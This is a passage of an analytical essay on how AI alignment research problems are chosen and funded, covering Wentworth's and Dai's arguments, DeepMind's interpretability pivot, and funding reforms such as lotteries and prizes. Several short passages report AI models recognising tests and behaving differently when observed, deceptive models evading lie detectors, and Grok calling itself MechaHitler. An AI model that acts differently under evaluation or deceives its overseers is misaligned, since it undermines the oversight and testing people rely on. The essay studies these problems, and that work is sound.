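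A different criticism of the account of Carol is that Wentworth is guessing at his opponents' motives, which one reviewer called "armchair psychologizing". Wentworth admits that he is speculating about researchers' thinking and that they would find it unfair. He also says that people who avoid hard problems will always find another excuse, so nothing they say in their own defence could count against his theory. The account of Alice and Bob doesn't have this weakness, because it works even if everyone is honest and clear-headed.

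Readers with many contacts in the field disagreed about what most researchers work on. One had met between 100 and 200 people working on AI safety and thought the vast majority had chosen comfortable problems. Another estimated that about 90 per cent of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked useful for the main problem. These impressions are weak evidence about the field as a whole, because the two readers knew different people and may have judged the work by different standards.

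Wentworth mostly blames recruitment. He thinks student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good, bring in fairly typical science undergraduates who lack the technical knowledge to start on the hard problems. He would rather recruit people with about as much knowledge as a postdoctoral physicist, and have them form a largely separate community. Figures from the MATS fellowship programme don't fit this account well. Only about a fifth of its recent fellows had been undergraduates, and student groups brought in fewer applicants than personal recommendations, social media posts or introductory courses.

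The evidence that physicists would do better is also thin. Wentworth bases the claim on people he has met, including many at the theory conference ILIAD. One of ILIAD's organisers shared some of his concerns but disliked the blanket dismissal, and called research on debate, Bob's subject, vitally important. Another reader thought the field needed people willing to stay confused for years more than people with a physicist's training. If so, the funders who stop paying Alice are driving away the people the field most needs.

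### When solving a problem brings release closer

Wei Dai's *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* argues that even a well-chosen problem might be better left unsolved. Dai assumes that leaders will hold back an AI system until its legible problems are solved, but will not wait for the illegible ones. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release closer and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that solving legible problems may do little good, or even harm, and that the most valuable thing a researcher can do is make an illegible problem legible.

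Much depends on the company. For example, suppose a legible problem will take six years to solve, or four if more researchers work on it, and an illegible problem will take ten.

| What researchers do | Company that waits for every legible problem | Company that releases in year 5 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | Releases in year 6, with the illegible problem unsolved | Both problems unsolved |
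| Put more people on the legible problem | Releases in year 4, with the illegible problem unsolved | Only the illegible problem unsolved |
| Make the illegible problem legible to leaders | Releases in year 10, with both problems solved | Both problems unsolved |

Dai is right about the first company. At the second company, more work on the legible problem makes the released system safer, and explaining the illegible problem achieves nothing.

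Several critics thought real companies were more like the second. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, had caused a scandal by calling itself MechaHitler. Dai replied that the argument could be restricted to problems that would hold up a release. For most companies, these include a model that helps terrorists build weapons or says openly that it wants to kill everyone.

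This reply saves the argument but makes it apply to far fewer cases. Another critic gave the example of a model specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave. Anthropic would probably not delay a system because its specification was mediocre, so improving the specification would make the system safer without hastening its release. To apply Dai's argument, a researcher has to know which problems a company would delay a release to solve, and outsiders can rarely tell.

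The history of training on human feedback gives Dai some support. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes in the 2026 essay *What just happened?* how alignment researchers at the leading companies developed the method. They saw it as a first step towards supervising more capable systems, but it also led to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that followed instructions. People preferred its answers to those of a model more than 100 times larger without this training. OpenAI then used ideas from InstructGPT in ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI.

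Christiano, who worked on training models with human feedback at OpenAI, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if the company had instead trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo doubts this. Even if Ngo is right, the case differs from Dai's argument because training on human feedback made the models more attractive to customers, whereas Dai is concerned with research that removes a leader's reason to wait. Alignment research that does neither, such as a better test for hidden deception, might even delay a release by revealing a fault.

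Wentworth was sympathetic to Dai's conclusion but uneasy about opposing a real improvement because other people will respond badly to it. He was more worried that solving legible problems makes the illegible ones worse, and gave human feedback as his main example. He may have meant that a model trained to please people can learn to hide its faults from them.

One reader of Dai's essay suggested that many alignment researchers who experiment on current models believe executives and politicians do not yet understand the problems they study. These researchers would see themselves as already working on problems that are illegible to the people who decide on releases. Dai thinks these problems are legible enough, or soon will be, and that philosophical questions are the neglected ones. Both sides could accept Dai's argument for working on illegible problems and still disagree about which projects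 it supports.

Dai also compares problems that are equally tractable, but in practice problems seldom are. One critic noted that a problem often becomes legible because researchers can finally demonstrate it in an experiment, which is also when they can test solutions. Dai advises researchers to consider leaving a problem once it becomes legible, but that may be when work on it becomes most productive.

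The original essay gave no examples of illegible problems because Dai feared that readers would fail to understand an example or would dismiss it. Dai later published a list of problems that Dai had tried to make more legible. One critic worried that many problems on any such list would be neglected for good reason. Some of the problems on Dai's list have since become more legible, so the list allows a rough check on Dai's judgement. But this check is more informative about the problems that have become legible than about those that remain obscure.

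### What sparse autoencoders taught DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, argued for fast feedback after a disappointing year with a popular method. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks, or work out in detail how the numbers inside them produce their behaviour. In December 2025 it announced that it was giving up this goal in favour of work it could test on current models.

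When a language model reads a word, the numbers inside it change. At any one point in the network, this activity is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which researchers call x. A single number in the list may not correspond to anything people would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to split x into parts that people can understand. It turns x into a much longer list of numbers, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero, and then uses this list to build a copy of x, called x̂. Researchers train the autoencoder to make the following quantity as small as possible:

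‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term measures how far the copy is from the original. The second penalises the autoencoder for using many parts at once, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Researchers hope that each part will then stand for one idea, such as a particular city or a mistake in computer code. They check by looking at which texts activate each part.

The team could measure how accurately an autoencoder copied the activity with a given number of active parts, and it found more accurate designs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after the announcement, Nanda says he does not think he learned much from this work in the first half of 2024. A perfect copy would have been extremely useful, but it seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew what a smaller error meant. If a new design cut the error from 20 per cent to 15, the remaining error could be meaningless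 noise or contain the one thing a safety researcher needed to see.

The team learned more when it began to ask what autoencoders could be used for. It chose proxy tasks, which are measurable and track progress towards a goal nobody can yet measure directly. For example, the team had predicted that a classifier built from an autoencoder's parts would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, because people could understand how it worked, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model.

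Nanda found that autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that researchers had not thought of. For instance, autoencoders helped reveal that models represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or place. When researchers already knew what they were looking for, simpler methods did better. These included linear probes, which detect an idea by taking a weighted sum of the model's activations, and steering vectors, which researchers add to or subtract from those activations to change the model's behaviour. The team concluded that autoencoders were useful but did not justify all the effort the field was putting into them.

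Nanda's favourite example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. When the company tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, it found none, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activity as it read a prompt about being in a test and another about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activity during the tests. With this change, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the subtraction itself could have caused some of this misbehaviour, but doubts that it did.

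The autoencoder work shows that fast feedback can also mislead. The copying score gave researchers a number to improve and made progress easy to see, much like the benchmark scores that occupy other machine learning researchers. But it failed the team's test for a proxy task, which is whether success would make researchers believe they had advanced towards the real goal. A better copying score would not have shown the team whether it was any closer to making AI safe, so Wentworth could fairly describe the team's first six months of 2024 as streetlighting.

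The new approach also limits how long researchers may follow their curiosity. Nanda's team aims to check after two weeks whether an idea shows promise, and to drop it or try another approach if it does not. "You need a thing that helps you fail fast," Nanda says. The team recommends extending this period only once without a successful proxy task, though it allows more time for inherently slow work, such as designing new kinds of network. This suits researchers who can run several experiments in two weeks, but a theorist with a ten-year question could check every two weeks for years and learn very little each time.

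### Curiosity and the path to impact

Ngo objected to how the team justified its research. The team asks people to begin with a theory of change, an account of how their work would help AGI go well. Ngo thinks this discourages important discoveries, which often come from curiosity about how things work. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. If they had considered only plans that seemed likely to be useful within ten years, they might have worked on something else.

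He said he worried less about the DeepMind team than about researchers elsewhere in AI safety who no longer try to solve the whole problem and look for modest improvements that companies might accept. He feared that newcomers would never learn that they could aim for a deep understanding of intelligence. A reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* similarly argued against Wentworth that people can do great work by following their curiosity and taste, without setting out to solve alignment. On this view, both Wentworth and the DeepMind team tie research too closely to a known problem.

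Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for following curiosity, because the curious people who found nothing are mostly forgotten. The DeepMind team accepts that the most important insights may come from undirected work and thinks some researchers should do it, though its members disagree about how many. But they point out that someone who spends many months on a difficult idea can't tell from persistence alone whether they are close to a breakthrough or wasting their time.

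Another reply to Ngo was that nearly all progress is incremental, and that many researchers sincerely believe small improvements can greatly reduce the risk. This reply is stronger if safeguards fail independently than if they fail together. Suppose a company has five safeguards, each of which would miss a dangerous action half the time. If their failures are unrelated, all five will miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. If they all fail in the same circumstances, such as when a system recognises that it is being observed, five are no better than one. People who expect unrelated failures therefore have good reason to keep adding safeguards, while those who expect a common cause have more reason to try to understand it better.

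One reader pointed out to Ngo that curiosity had driven much of the progress in AI that created the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thought, but that the field set this aim aside when it began to pursue legible measures of performance. He admitted that it is easy to make history fit such a theory. If he is right, these measures helped researchers move very quickly towards capable systems but did not bring much understanding of how those systems work.

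In *What just happened?*, Ngo adds an argument about self-deception. The future could go so many ways that a clever person can nearly always describe one in which their preferred project helps. Some alignment researchers defended work that sped up AI by arguing that progress now would leave less room for a sudden jump later. Ngo says people made this case for better algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness of AI, and assumed each time that something else would limit the pace. But if researchers speed up every input, nothing is left to slow progress later.

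He thinks many people in the field wanted to do something that felt important, and that such work tends to bring money, prestige and closeness to power. He counts these among his own reasons for joining OpenAI. He therefore recommends research that rewards deep investigation over research that seems helpful only at the margin.

This is one insider's history, and Ngo, like Wentworth, is partly guessing at motives. Someone who sincerely believed safety research needed larger models would have acted much like someone who wanted an excuse to build them. Still, his argument reveals a gap in the DeepMind team's method. A proxy task can show that a researcher's claim about a model is true, but the researcher must still choose the larger goal by imagining how the future might go, which leaves plenty of room for wishful thinking.

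### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

Proxy tasks can also mislead researchers who choose them honestly. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model tells itself that it should lie. The detector could score perfectly on a test made up of such cases and still miss a model that deceives people more carefully. Researchers who spent a year raising that score would only get better at detecting careless lying.

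The team advises researchers to look regularly for ways a proxy might differ from the goal, to try their methods on new kinds of data, and to change the proxy when it stops being useful. The team says little about who should do this, how often, or what result should lead them to abandon a proxy. A researcher whose papers and reputation rest on a particular test is poorly placed to decide that the test has become worthless.

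Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are an example of a proxy that failed. They were supposed to measure how the model would behave in real use, but they became misleading when it learned to recognise them. A result of zero surprised people enough that they looked for an explanation. If the rate had fallen from 10 per cent to 7, researchers might have credited their latest training method and not investigated further.

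More capable models could make drift harder to notice, because a method can pass every proxy task on today's models but fail on a later model that works differently. The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models fairly closely. If they don't, most experimental safety research will lose some of its value, and much of the theory may too.

### Distorted and sensible choices

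Wentworth thinks incentives favour easy problems with quick results, while the DeepMind team thinks researchers' personalities and incentives favour basic science that satisfies their curiosity. The team therefore thinks most researchers should become more practical. Each could be right about a different group of researchers. AE Studio's respondents rated theory lowest among research directions, which fits Wentworth's view a little better, but people may love theory and still rate its usefulness low.

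Counting how many researchers work on a problem doesn't show why they chose it. It would be more informative to see what they do when a tractable problem stops yielding anything useful. Like the drunk who is unsure where his keys are, a sensible researcher should move on after a careful search has failed. A researcher who mainly wants credit has reason to stay as long as reviewers accept the papers. It counts in the field's favour that a DeepMind team dropped autoencoders, a fashionable method on which it had spent most of a year. But the team had secure funding and a well-known leader, and teams that carry on with a failing method rarely announce it.

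Researchers could also write down, before they start, what result would persuade them to stop. This would be a fair test of Wentworth's account of Carol. She should usually stop when she said she would if she has chosen sensibly, but find a new reason to continue each time an old one fails if she is avoiding the hard problem. A few researchers would change their minds for good reasons, so the test would be more reliable for a large group than for any one person.

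Old results offer another test, one that doesn't require waiting for superintelligent AI. Researchers could take the methods that were most popular on the models of a few years ago, along with some neglected ones, and see which still work on current models. If the popular methods lasted no better than the neglected ones, their popularity probably owed little to good judgement. The comparison would be unfair to theory, which often produces no method to try. It would also count a method that still works as a success, even if the method had never mattered.

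Dai's argument depends on different evidence, such as records of release decisions. These could show whether a company ever held back a system because of a particular unsolved problem, and how soon it released the system after researchers solved it. Without such records, people can only guess which kinds of research bring releases closer.

Wentworth's claim about physicists would be the hardest to test. An experimenter could give physicists and typical newcomers the same hard problem and compare their progress after a year, but the theorists best placed to judge that progress disagree about what the problem is. A judge might prefer the group whose ideas were closer to their own.

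The same difficulty affects any slow field that lacks an outside check. When nobody can tell which work is good, people rely on the opinions of respected researchers. Newcomers then gain respect by doing work those researchers like and by sharing their beliefs, and eventually become the judges themselves. The economist Robin Hanson similarly distinguishes between getting ahead in an organisation by supporting decisions that later prove right and by supporting decisions that are already popular. The first way works only if results arrive in time to affect careers.

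Critics have made this complaint about both sides of the dispute. One wrote that many classic alignment ideas make no testable predictions until dangerous AI is arriving, which protects the people who hold them from being proved wrong before then. Others said that, without agreed standards, researchers could win attention with new terminology or impressive mathematics that proved nothing useful. A long-standing sceptic of interpretability said that reverse-engineering had dominated the field for years because researchers admired its leading figures. That approach produced plenty of experiments, so experiments alone do not prevent deference.

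So a field can be slow without being honest. If funders stopped asking for quick results and put nothing in their place, Alice could stay, but so could someone who was merely good at sounding profound. One reader of Wentworth's essay suggested that funders ask forecasters to predict how much the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would like a project in five years. This would reward people for predicting the institute's opinion, which they could do without learning anything about AI.

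## Reforms of research funding and assessment

### Funding people for long periods

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses scientists instead of projects. It employs them and pays for much of their research while they stay at their own universities, so it protects their jobs as well as their research. In the 1990s an appointment lasted five years, and investigators could drop a line of work whenever they liked. The first review was fairly forgiving, and the institute phased out funding for those who failed a review. An NIH grant, by comparison, typically lasted three to five years and paid for a project described in advance.

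The institute's terms are close to those that Manso's theory recommends for encouraging exploration. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tested the effects of such terms in *Incentives and Creativity* by comparing 73 scientists appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. They gave more weight to the award winners who most resembled the appointees, then compared how each group's work changed after the appointment date.

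By the preferred estimates, appointment raised a scientist's number of papers by 39 per cent and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. It also led to 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than any the scientist had written before. The appointees' subject keywords were newer and changed more, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

Azoulay and colleagues take the extra flops as a sign that the appointees took more risks. But total output rose by 39 per cent, so flops made up about the same share of it as before, while the share of hits rose by roughly 40 per cent. Scientists who simply had more money and better staff might have produced a similar pattern. The appointees' new keywords are better evidence that they were exploring.

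Weighting can adjust only for what a study measures, such as past papers and awards. The institute's reviewers were experts who could also judge what each candidate was likely to do next. If they were good at spotting scientists on the verge of a major discovery, those scientists would have done well under NIH rules too. Comparing people with their own earlier work corrects for lasting differences in ability, but not for reviewers choosing people who were about to make a discovery.

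Appointees in the Howard Hughes study also received money, freedom, expert criticism and prestige, so the study cannot show how much the longer horizon contributed. In Myers and Tham's survey, longer grants alone changed professors' plans very little, which suggests that the rest of the package mattered. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) still considers the Howard Hughes study the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work.

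Longer grants leave fewer openings for newcomers. An agency that can support 1,000 scientists at a time has about 333 places to fill each year if grants last three years, but about 143 if they last seven. With longer grants, the agency also has less chance to correct a bad choice, so it will probably favour people with long records. A young theorist would find it harder to get a grant, though life would be easier for those who got one.

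Younger researchers also have the most to gain from reform. A 2026 Perspective in *Nature Human Behaviour* argues that the consequences of taking intellectual risks fall most heavily on researchers without permanent posts or their own funding. HKU's *Giving Scientific Creativity Room to Thrive* (2026) reports that the Perspective calls for longer-term funding, dedicated money for risky research, less administration and more stable careers. The Perspective reviews earlier research and does not test these reforms. Some of its evidence concerns harm that would matter regardless of what people studied, such as the symptoms of depression reported by more than a third of doctoral students in the studies it cites.

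The US National Science Foundation plans experiments on the length of awards, the speed of funding and methods of review, but has no results yet. In August 2026 it opened competitions worth over $1.5 billion in which researchers can ask for up to five years of support where the science justifies it. If applicants choose the length themselves, those with slow projects will ask for longer awards, and simply comparing long and short awards will not tell the agency much about what the extra years achieved.

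### The price of changing subject

A funder that wants more work on a neglected question can also fund that work directly. The NIH does this with targeted competitions, which typically set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject such as childhood brain tumours. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, the economist Kyle Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. He found that the winners published more than the losers, and that their papers were closer to the subject the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four or five years.

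Myers also estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. He measured how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to the aims of each competition, then looked at who chose to enter. If scientists enter a competition far from their earlier work only when a lot of money is available, their choices show how reluctant they are to change direction. For a change of 30 per cent, which is common in his data, a scientist would expect about $4 million. That is more than the NIH awards under any of its usual schemes, and about 13 times the median grant of $300,000 in Myers and Tham's survey.

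The $4 million is research money, not a personal fee. Someone who changes subject may need new equipment and staff with different training, and will publish less while learning. They may also struggle to renew a grant, since Azoulay and Greenblatt found that investigators who pivoted had their grants renewed less often. Myers knows of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of a laboratory.

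Myers's estimate applies to changes of subject, and a slow goal doesn't always require one. A theorist who has been publishing side results on neural networks could return to the ten-year question without new skills or equipment. Persuading the benchmark researcher to take up the theorist's question would cost far more. Paying newcomers before they specialise may be cheaper than moving established scientists, although Myers did not test this. The effects also faded, which suggests that a five-year programme for a ten-year question could lose many of its researchers halfway through.

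### Lotteries among good proposals

Grant panels are not very reliable at choosing between proposals of similar quality. Wang describes an Australian study that used the spread of reviewers' scores to simulate what other reviewers would have decided. Of the 620 proposals that won funding, 59 per cent would have been turned down under some sets of reviewers. If the choice is already partly luck, a funder could reject the weak proposals and draw lots among the rest.

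A lottery among proposals that pass a quality check could help a slow project that reviewers consider good but rarely exciting. Suppose a funder has money for a third of these proposals. One that reviewers always rank in the lower half will never be funded if the funder selects by rank, but it has a one-in-three chance in a lottery. The lottery does not help projects that fail the quality check.

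*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) makes a different case for drawing lots, arguing that when good projects outnumber grants, scientists waste effort trying to outdo one another's proposals. In a lottery, they need only do enough to qualify. Universities might also stop treating grants as a measure of merit if everyone knew they were awarded by luck, which would weaken one of the pressures on junior staff.

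*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that a draw among all acceptable proposals can fund a weak proposal over a clearly better one. The Swiss National Science Foundation reduces this problem by drawing lots only near the funding line. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which statisticians estimate each proposal's rank and how uncertain that rank is. Similar proposals enter the draw if their range of plausible ranks includes the funding line, while proposals clearly above the line are funded without a draw.

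The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, compared jury selection with a lottery within one programme for bold ideas. A jury that did not know the applicants' names sorted shortlisted proposals into top, good enough for the lottery, and not fundable. The foundation funded the jury's choices and also drew winners from a pool of the top and good-enough proposals. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), which reports a talk by the programme's director, says that researchers chosen by the jury and by the lottery had very similar publications, patents and later careers. Women's share of grants rose from one in six to one in four, which the foundation says matched their share of applicants.

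The similar results could mean that the jury could not tell the best proposals from the merely good ones, or that publications and patents are too crude a measure to show the difference. The programme made only 183 grants from more than 5,000 applications, including those from before the lottery began, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference.

New Zealand's grant lottery allowed an experiment on how winning funding affects researchers' output. Since 2013 the Health Research Council has used a draw to award grants of NZ$150,000, lasting up to two years, to applicants who pass an initial review. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 winners and losers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 5 per cent fewer papers than losers, but the plausible range ran from 33 per cent fewer to 39 per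 cent more. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, told Oxford's HERC, a health economics centre, that the results were inconclusive. The study compared having a grant with not having one, so it does not show whether a lottery picks better projects than a panel would.

Lotteries can change who applies. In 2022 the British Academy began drawing lots for its small grants in the humanities and social sciences, which are worth up to £10,000 over two years. Applications per round rose from about 600 to more than 1,100, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11 to 17 per cent. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation … change the characteristics of applicants?*, compared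 the scheme with the academy's others and attributed about 500 extra applicants a year to the change.

Extra applicants reduce everyone's chance of winning and use up some of the time a lottery is meant to save. In the 2025–26 round, the British Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications. It has extended its lottery trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to judge the results of two-year grants.

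Holding the draw before applicants write full proposals saves much more time. A German foundation that supports new ideas in university teaching did this in 2023 and 2024. In 2024 it received 6,033 short expressions of interest, drew 500 at random, and sent the resulting 461 proposals to reviewers, who helped it choose 152 winners. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the process cost a total of €4.2 million in working time for everyone involved, and that ordinary review would have cost €13.1 million, more than a quarter of the €50 million available. The estimate for ordinary review depends on applicants' guesses about whether they would have submitted full proposals. The saving may also differ in research, since these grants were for teaching.

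Drawing lots early saves the funder work because it never has to look closely at most ideas. Only about 3 per cent of eligible applicants in the German scheme received a grant, and a researcher who needs ten years of support could hardly plan a career around such odds. The British and New Zealand grants last two years at most. A lottery may get an unusual project past a panel, but the researcher still has to show results or win again soon afterwards.

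The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* concludes, after simulations and trials, that the evidence does not show lotteries to be highly effective. Funders still need imperfect reviews to decide who enters the draw, as Coe explains in *Metascience comes of age*. The unit had better results from asking applicants to review one another, which shortened decisions by about three months. It also found that agreement between scores, measured from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. More reviewers would make a slow project's score depend less on luck, but they would not help if most reviewers in the field thought slow projects were a poor use of money.

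### Golden tickets

Some funders let a single reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in one programme this power since 2017, and the NSF has proposed trials of what it calls golden tickets. The reasoning is that one enthusiastic reviewer may have noticed something that the average score doesn't reflect. The scientists studied by Carson and colleagues seemed to agree, since they preferred projects that divided reviewers.

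Wang tested this reasoning on 10,625 papers that ICLR, the machine learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024. Rejected grant proposals rarely leave any result to measure, but authors can publish a rejected paper elsewhere and collect citations. Wang supposed that the conference had accepted 10 per cent more papers each year, and compared several ways of choosing them. One rule favoured papers with a single score that was unusually high given the paper's average. Another chose the papers with the highest averages.

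The papers with the best averages later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than those with one strong supporter, which did about as well as papers drawn at random. Wang's main count covered two years, and the gap was larger in the other citation windows Wang examined. The two-year count alone might have been unfair to bold papers, because novel work tends to gain citations slowly.

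The ICLR reviewers had no golden tickets, however. They gave a high score to every paper they liked, while a reviewer with only one golden ticket might save it for an exceptional proposal. Finished conference papers are also easier to judge than research plans. Still, the results are a good reason to compare golden tickets with funding the runners-up, which costs the same, before adopting the tickets widely.

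Giving programme managers more discretion may come closer to what supporters of golden tickets want. Wang cites a study of ARPA-E, an American energy research agency whose programme directors make the final choice of proposals. The directors tended to pick proposals that divided reviewers, and their projects showed no significant loss in short-term performance. A director who stays in touch with a project can also judge later whether a slow project is still making progress, but this gives one person's taste a great deal of influence.

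### Changing how committees judge researchers

Even when funders offer longer grants or award them by lottery, hiring committees can still judge researchers by counting their papers. Three international initiatives try to change how researchers are assessed. The 2013 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) asks institutions to stop judging researchers by the impact factors of the journals they publish in. More than 27,000 individuals had signed it by March 2026. The 2015 Leiden Manifesto sets out ten principles for using numbers in assessment, including that expert judgement should come first and that the people assessed should be able to check the data. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which grew out of an agreement published in 2022, promise to rely mainly on qualitative judgement and to publish plans for changing their own assessment rules.

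These reforms are meant to lower the reward for measured work, Holmstrom and Milgrom's α, throughout a field rather than at one university. They could also remove a known bias against novel papers, which do badly on the citation counts and impact factors that committees use most. Some funders have gone further and ask for a narrative CV, in which applicants describe their contributions in prose. A theorist who has not found a proof could use one to explain what three years of failed attempts had ruled out.

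No study appears to show that DORA, the Leiden Manifesto or CoARA has changed what researchers study. Counting signatures or rewritten promotion rules would not show this, since a committee can adopt new wording and still judge candidates by the journals they publish in. Researchers may also keep to quick projects in case they need a job at a university that has not changed how it assesses them. Even if the reforms worked well, they would probably take years to affect research goals.

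Institutions joined at different times, so economists could compare them before and after joining. They would need to follow individual researchers and record when long projects began and ended and what the researchers published. The comparison would still be imperfect because the universities that joined first may already have been the most tolerant of slow work.

Relying on expert judgement disadvantages people without a reputation. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, reviewers thought much better of the same paper when they saw a Nobel laureate's name on it. A short list of publications is a crude guide to someone's ability, but a committee that reads a narrative instead may favour candidates who are famous, write persuasively or have well-known supporters. Anonymous review can reduce this problem for proposals, but a hiring committee has to know who the candidates are.

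### Prizes and payment after success

A funder can avoid judging slow work early by paying only when it succeeds. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. It pays only after a solution has been published and mathematicians have had at least two years to examine it. The prizes have no deadline, so a solution that takes 30 years earns as much as one that takes three.

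Researchers receive a prize only after they succeed, so they have to find the money for the work in the meantime. Suppose someone spends $100,000 a year on the slow project from the invented example above, which succeeds at a rate of 0.15 a year. The average wait is 6.7 years, so a prize of about $667,000 would cover the average cost. But there is a 22 per cent chance of no result after ten years, by which time the researcher would have spent $1 million. A bigger prize would make the project more attractive, but it wouldn't help the researcher cover living expenses before the project succeeds.

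A company or a rich university could afford to back ten such people and let the successes pay for the failures. Prizes therefore work best for researchers who can already raise money. Their backers still have to decide early whom to support, and an impatient investor may judge researchers sooner than a grant panel would. A funder could combine steady support with a prize by paying a modest salary throughout and a large bonus at the end. Similarly, players in Ederer and Manso's experiment did better when they could count on finishing the game.

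Money may also have little to do with why people attempt the hardest problems. The mathematician Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in 2002 and 2003. The Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him the $1 million prize in 2010, and he turned it down. Perelman did not need the prize as an incentive, so his success is poor evidence that prizes attract people to slow goals. Jin and colleagues found that topics grew after their researchers won prizes, but those prizes were awarded for past work rather than offered in advance.

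A prize sponsor must also define success beforehand. This is straightforward for a famous conjecture, but much harder for a question such as why large neural networks work on new data, where part of the task is to decide what a good answer would look like. If the sponsor picks a measurable substitute, researchers will pursue that instead. According to AERA's *OSTP Releases “Science: A New Golden Age” Report*, a 2026 White House report recommends that American agencies test prizes. These tests would be more useful if they included some questions for which success is hard to define.

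### Organisations built around one goal

Kitcher's chemists stayed with the crowded method because none of them could gain by switching alone. A new organisation can solve that problem by hiring a whole team at once. Focused research organisations do this to build a single tool or dataset that is too large for one university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. They usually have funding for about five to seven years, and then close or pass their work on. Staff earn salaries for building the tool or dataset, so they don't each need to publish papers as lead author.

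In May 2026 the NSF committed up to $1.5 billion over ten years to X-Labs, a similar idea. X-Labs are independent teams of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs outside traditional institutions. The first competitions are for scientific instruments and quantum technology. Teams receive money as they reach agreed milestones, and the agency hopes they will turn early prototypes into products that private investors will support.

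Milestones suit a goal like sequencing the human genome, where a team can plan the steps and everyone can count them. A theorist might have no milestone to promise honestly for the third year except a list of failed ideas. If payment depended on milestones, the theorist would have reason to promise side results sure to arrive on time. Funding the programme for ten years also doesn't necessarily fund each team for that long.

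A fixed closing date lets a funder stop without dismissing anyone, but staff will be looking for jobs in the last year or two. Those who hope to return to a university may want papers to show for their time. The model has no long record yet, and it would be difficult to test fairly because funders choose unusually able founders and well-planned projects. Even if a project succeeded, the same people might have succeeded with an ordinary grant of the same size.

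### Protecting unproductive work

The main objection to patient funding and assessment is that they also protect people who are achieving nothing. Some may have stopped trying, while others work hard on an idea that failed years ago because they can't bring themselves to abandon it. Funding them leaves less money for newcomers with better ideas. Gross and Bergstrom's model shows why a community that cannot see how hard researchers work keeps asking for results.

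One reform would keep the reviews but change what reviewers look for. They could ask what the researcher has tried, why it failed, what is now ruled out, and what would persuade the researcher to stop. A mathematician can show a proof of a special case, and a biologist can show that an instrument works before it has produced any findings. Journals already do something similar for single studies with registered reports. They review the question and methods, and agree to publish before anyone knows the result.

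The earlier invented example suggests how much this could help. Of 100 people on slow projects, 20 do nothing and 80 work hard, but 51 of the hard workers still have no result by year three. The table compares ways of dealing with the 71 people without results. A careful reader of their notes spots 80 per cent of the idle and wrongly suspects 10 per cent of the hard workers. The figures for a poor reader are 60 and 40 per cent.

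| What the committee does in year three | Idle people dismissed | Hard workers dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses everyone without a result | 20 | 51 |
| Follows a careful reader | 16 | 5 |
| Follows a poor reader | 12 | 20 |
| Dismisses nobody | 0 | 0 |

Funders can more easily wait for results when reviewers are good at judging unfinished work. Reviewers who judge it poorly reject more hard-working researchers than idle ones, but they still reject far fewer hard-working researchers than a committee that insists on results. Experts' ability to judge unfinished work probably varies a great deal between fields. They should do best where partial results are easy to check, as in mathematics, and worst where they disagree about what the problem is.

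Assessing researchers by reading notes and interviewing people takes far longer than counting papers, and the few specialists who could do it well may be friends or rivals of the person under review. Some researchers would also adapt by keeping impressive records of aimless work, and others by choosing goals that break neatly into stages because those are easier to defend. A funder could limit both problems by reviewing less often and reading a few things closely, such as the best partial result and the most informative failure.

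Another reform is to make it easier for researchers to abandon a failing project. Howard Hughes investigators who lost their appointments still had time to find other funding, and in Manso's theory workers explore more readily when an early failure does not end their job. Researchers who know they will have a year or two to start something else have less reason to defend a hopeless project. This protection also costs money, and it gives idle researchers an extra year or two of pay, but it may persuade some hard-working ones to admit sooner that an idea has failed.

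## Institutions for slow alignment research

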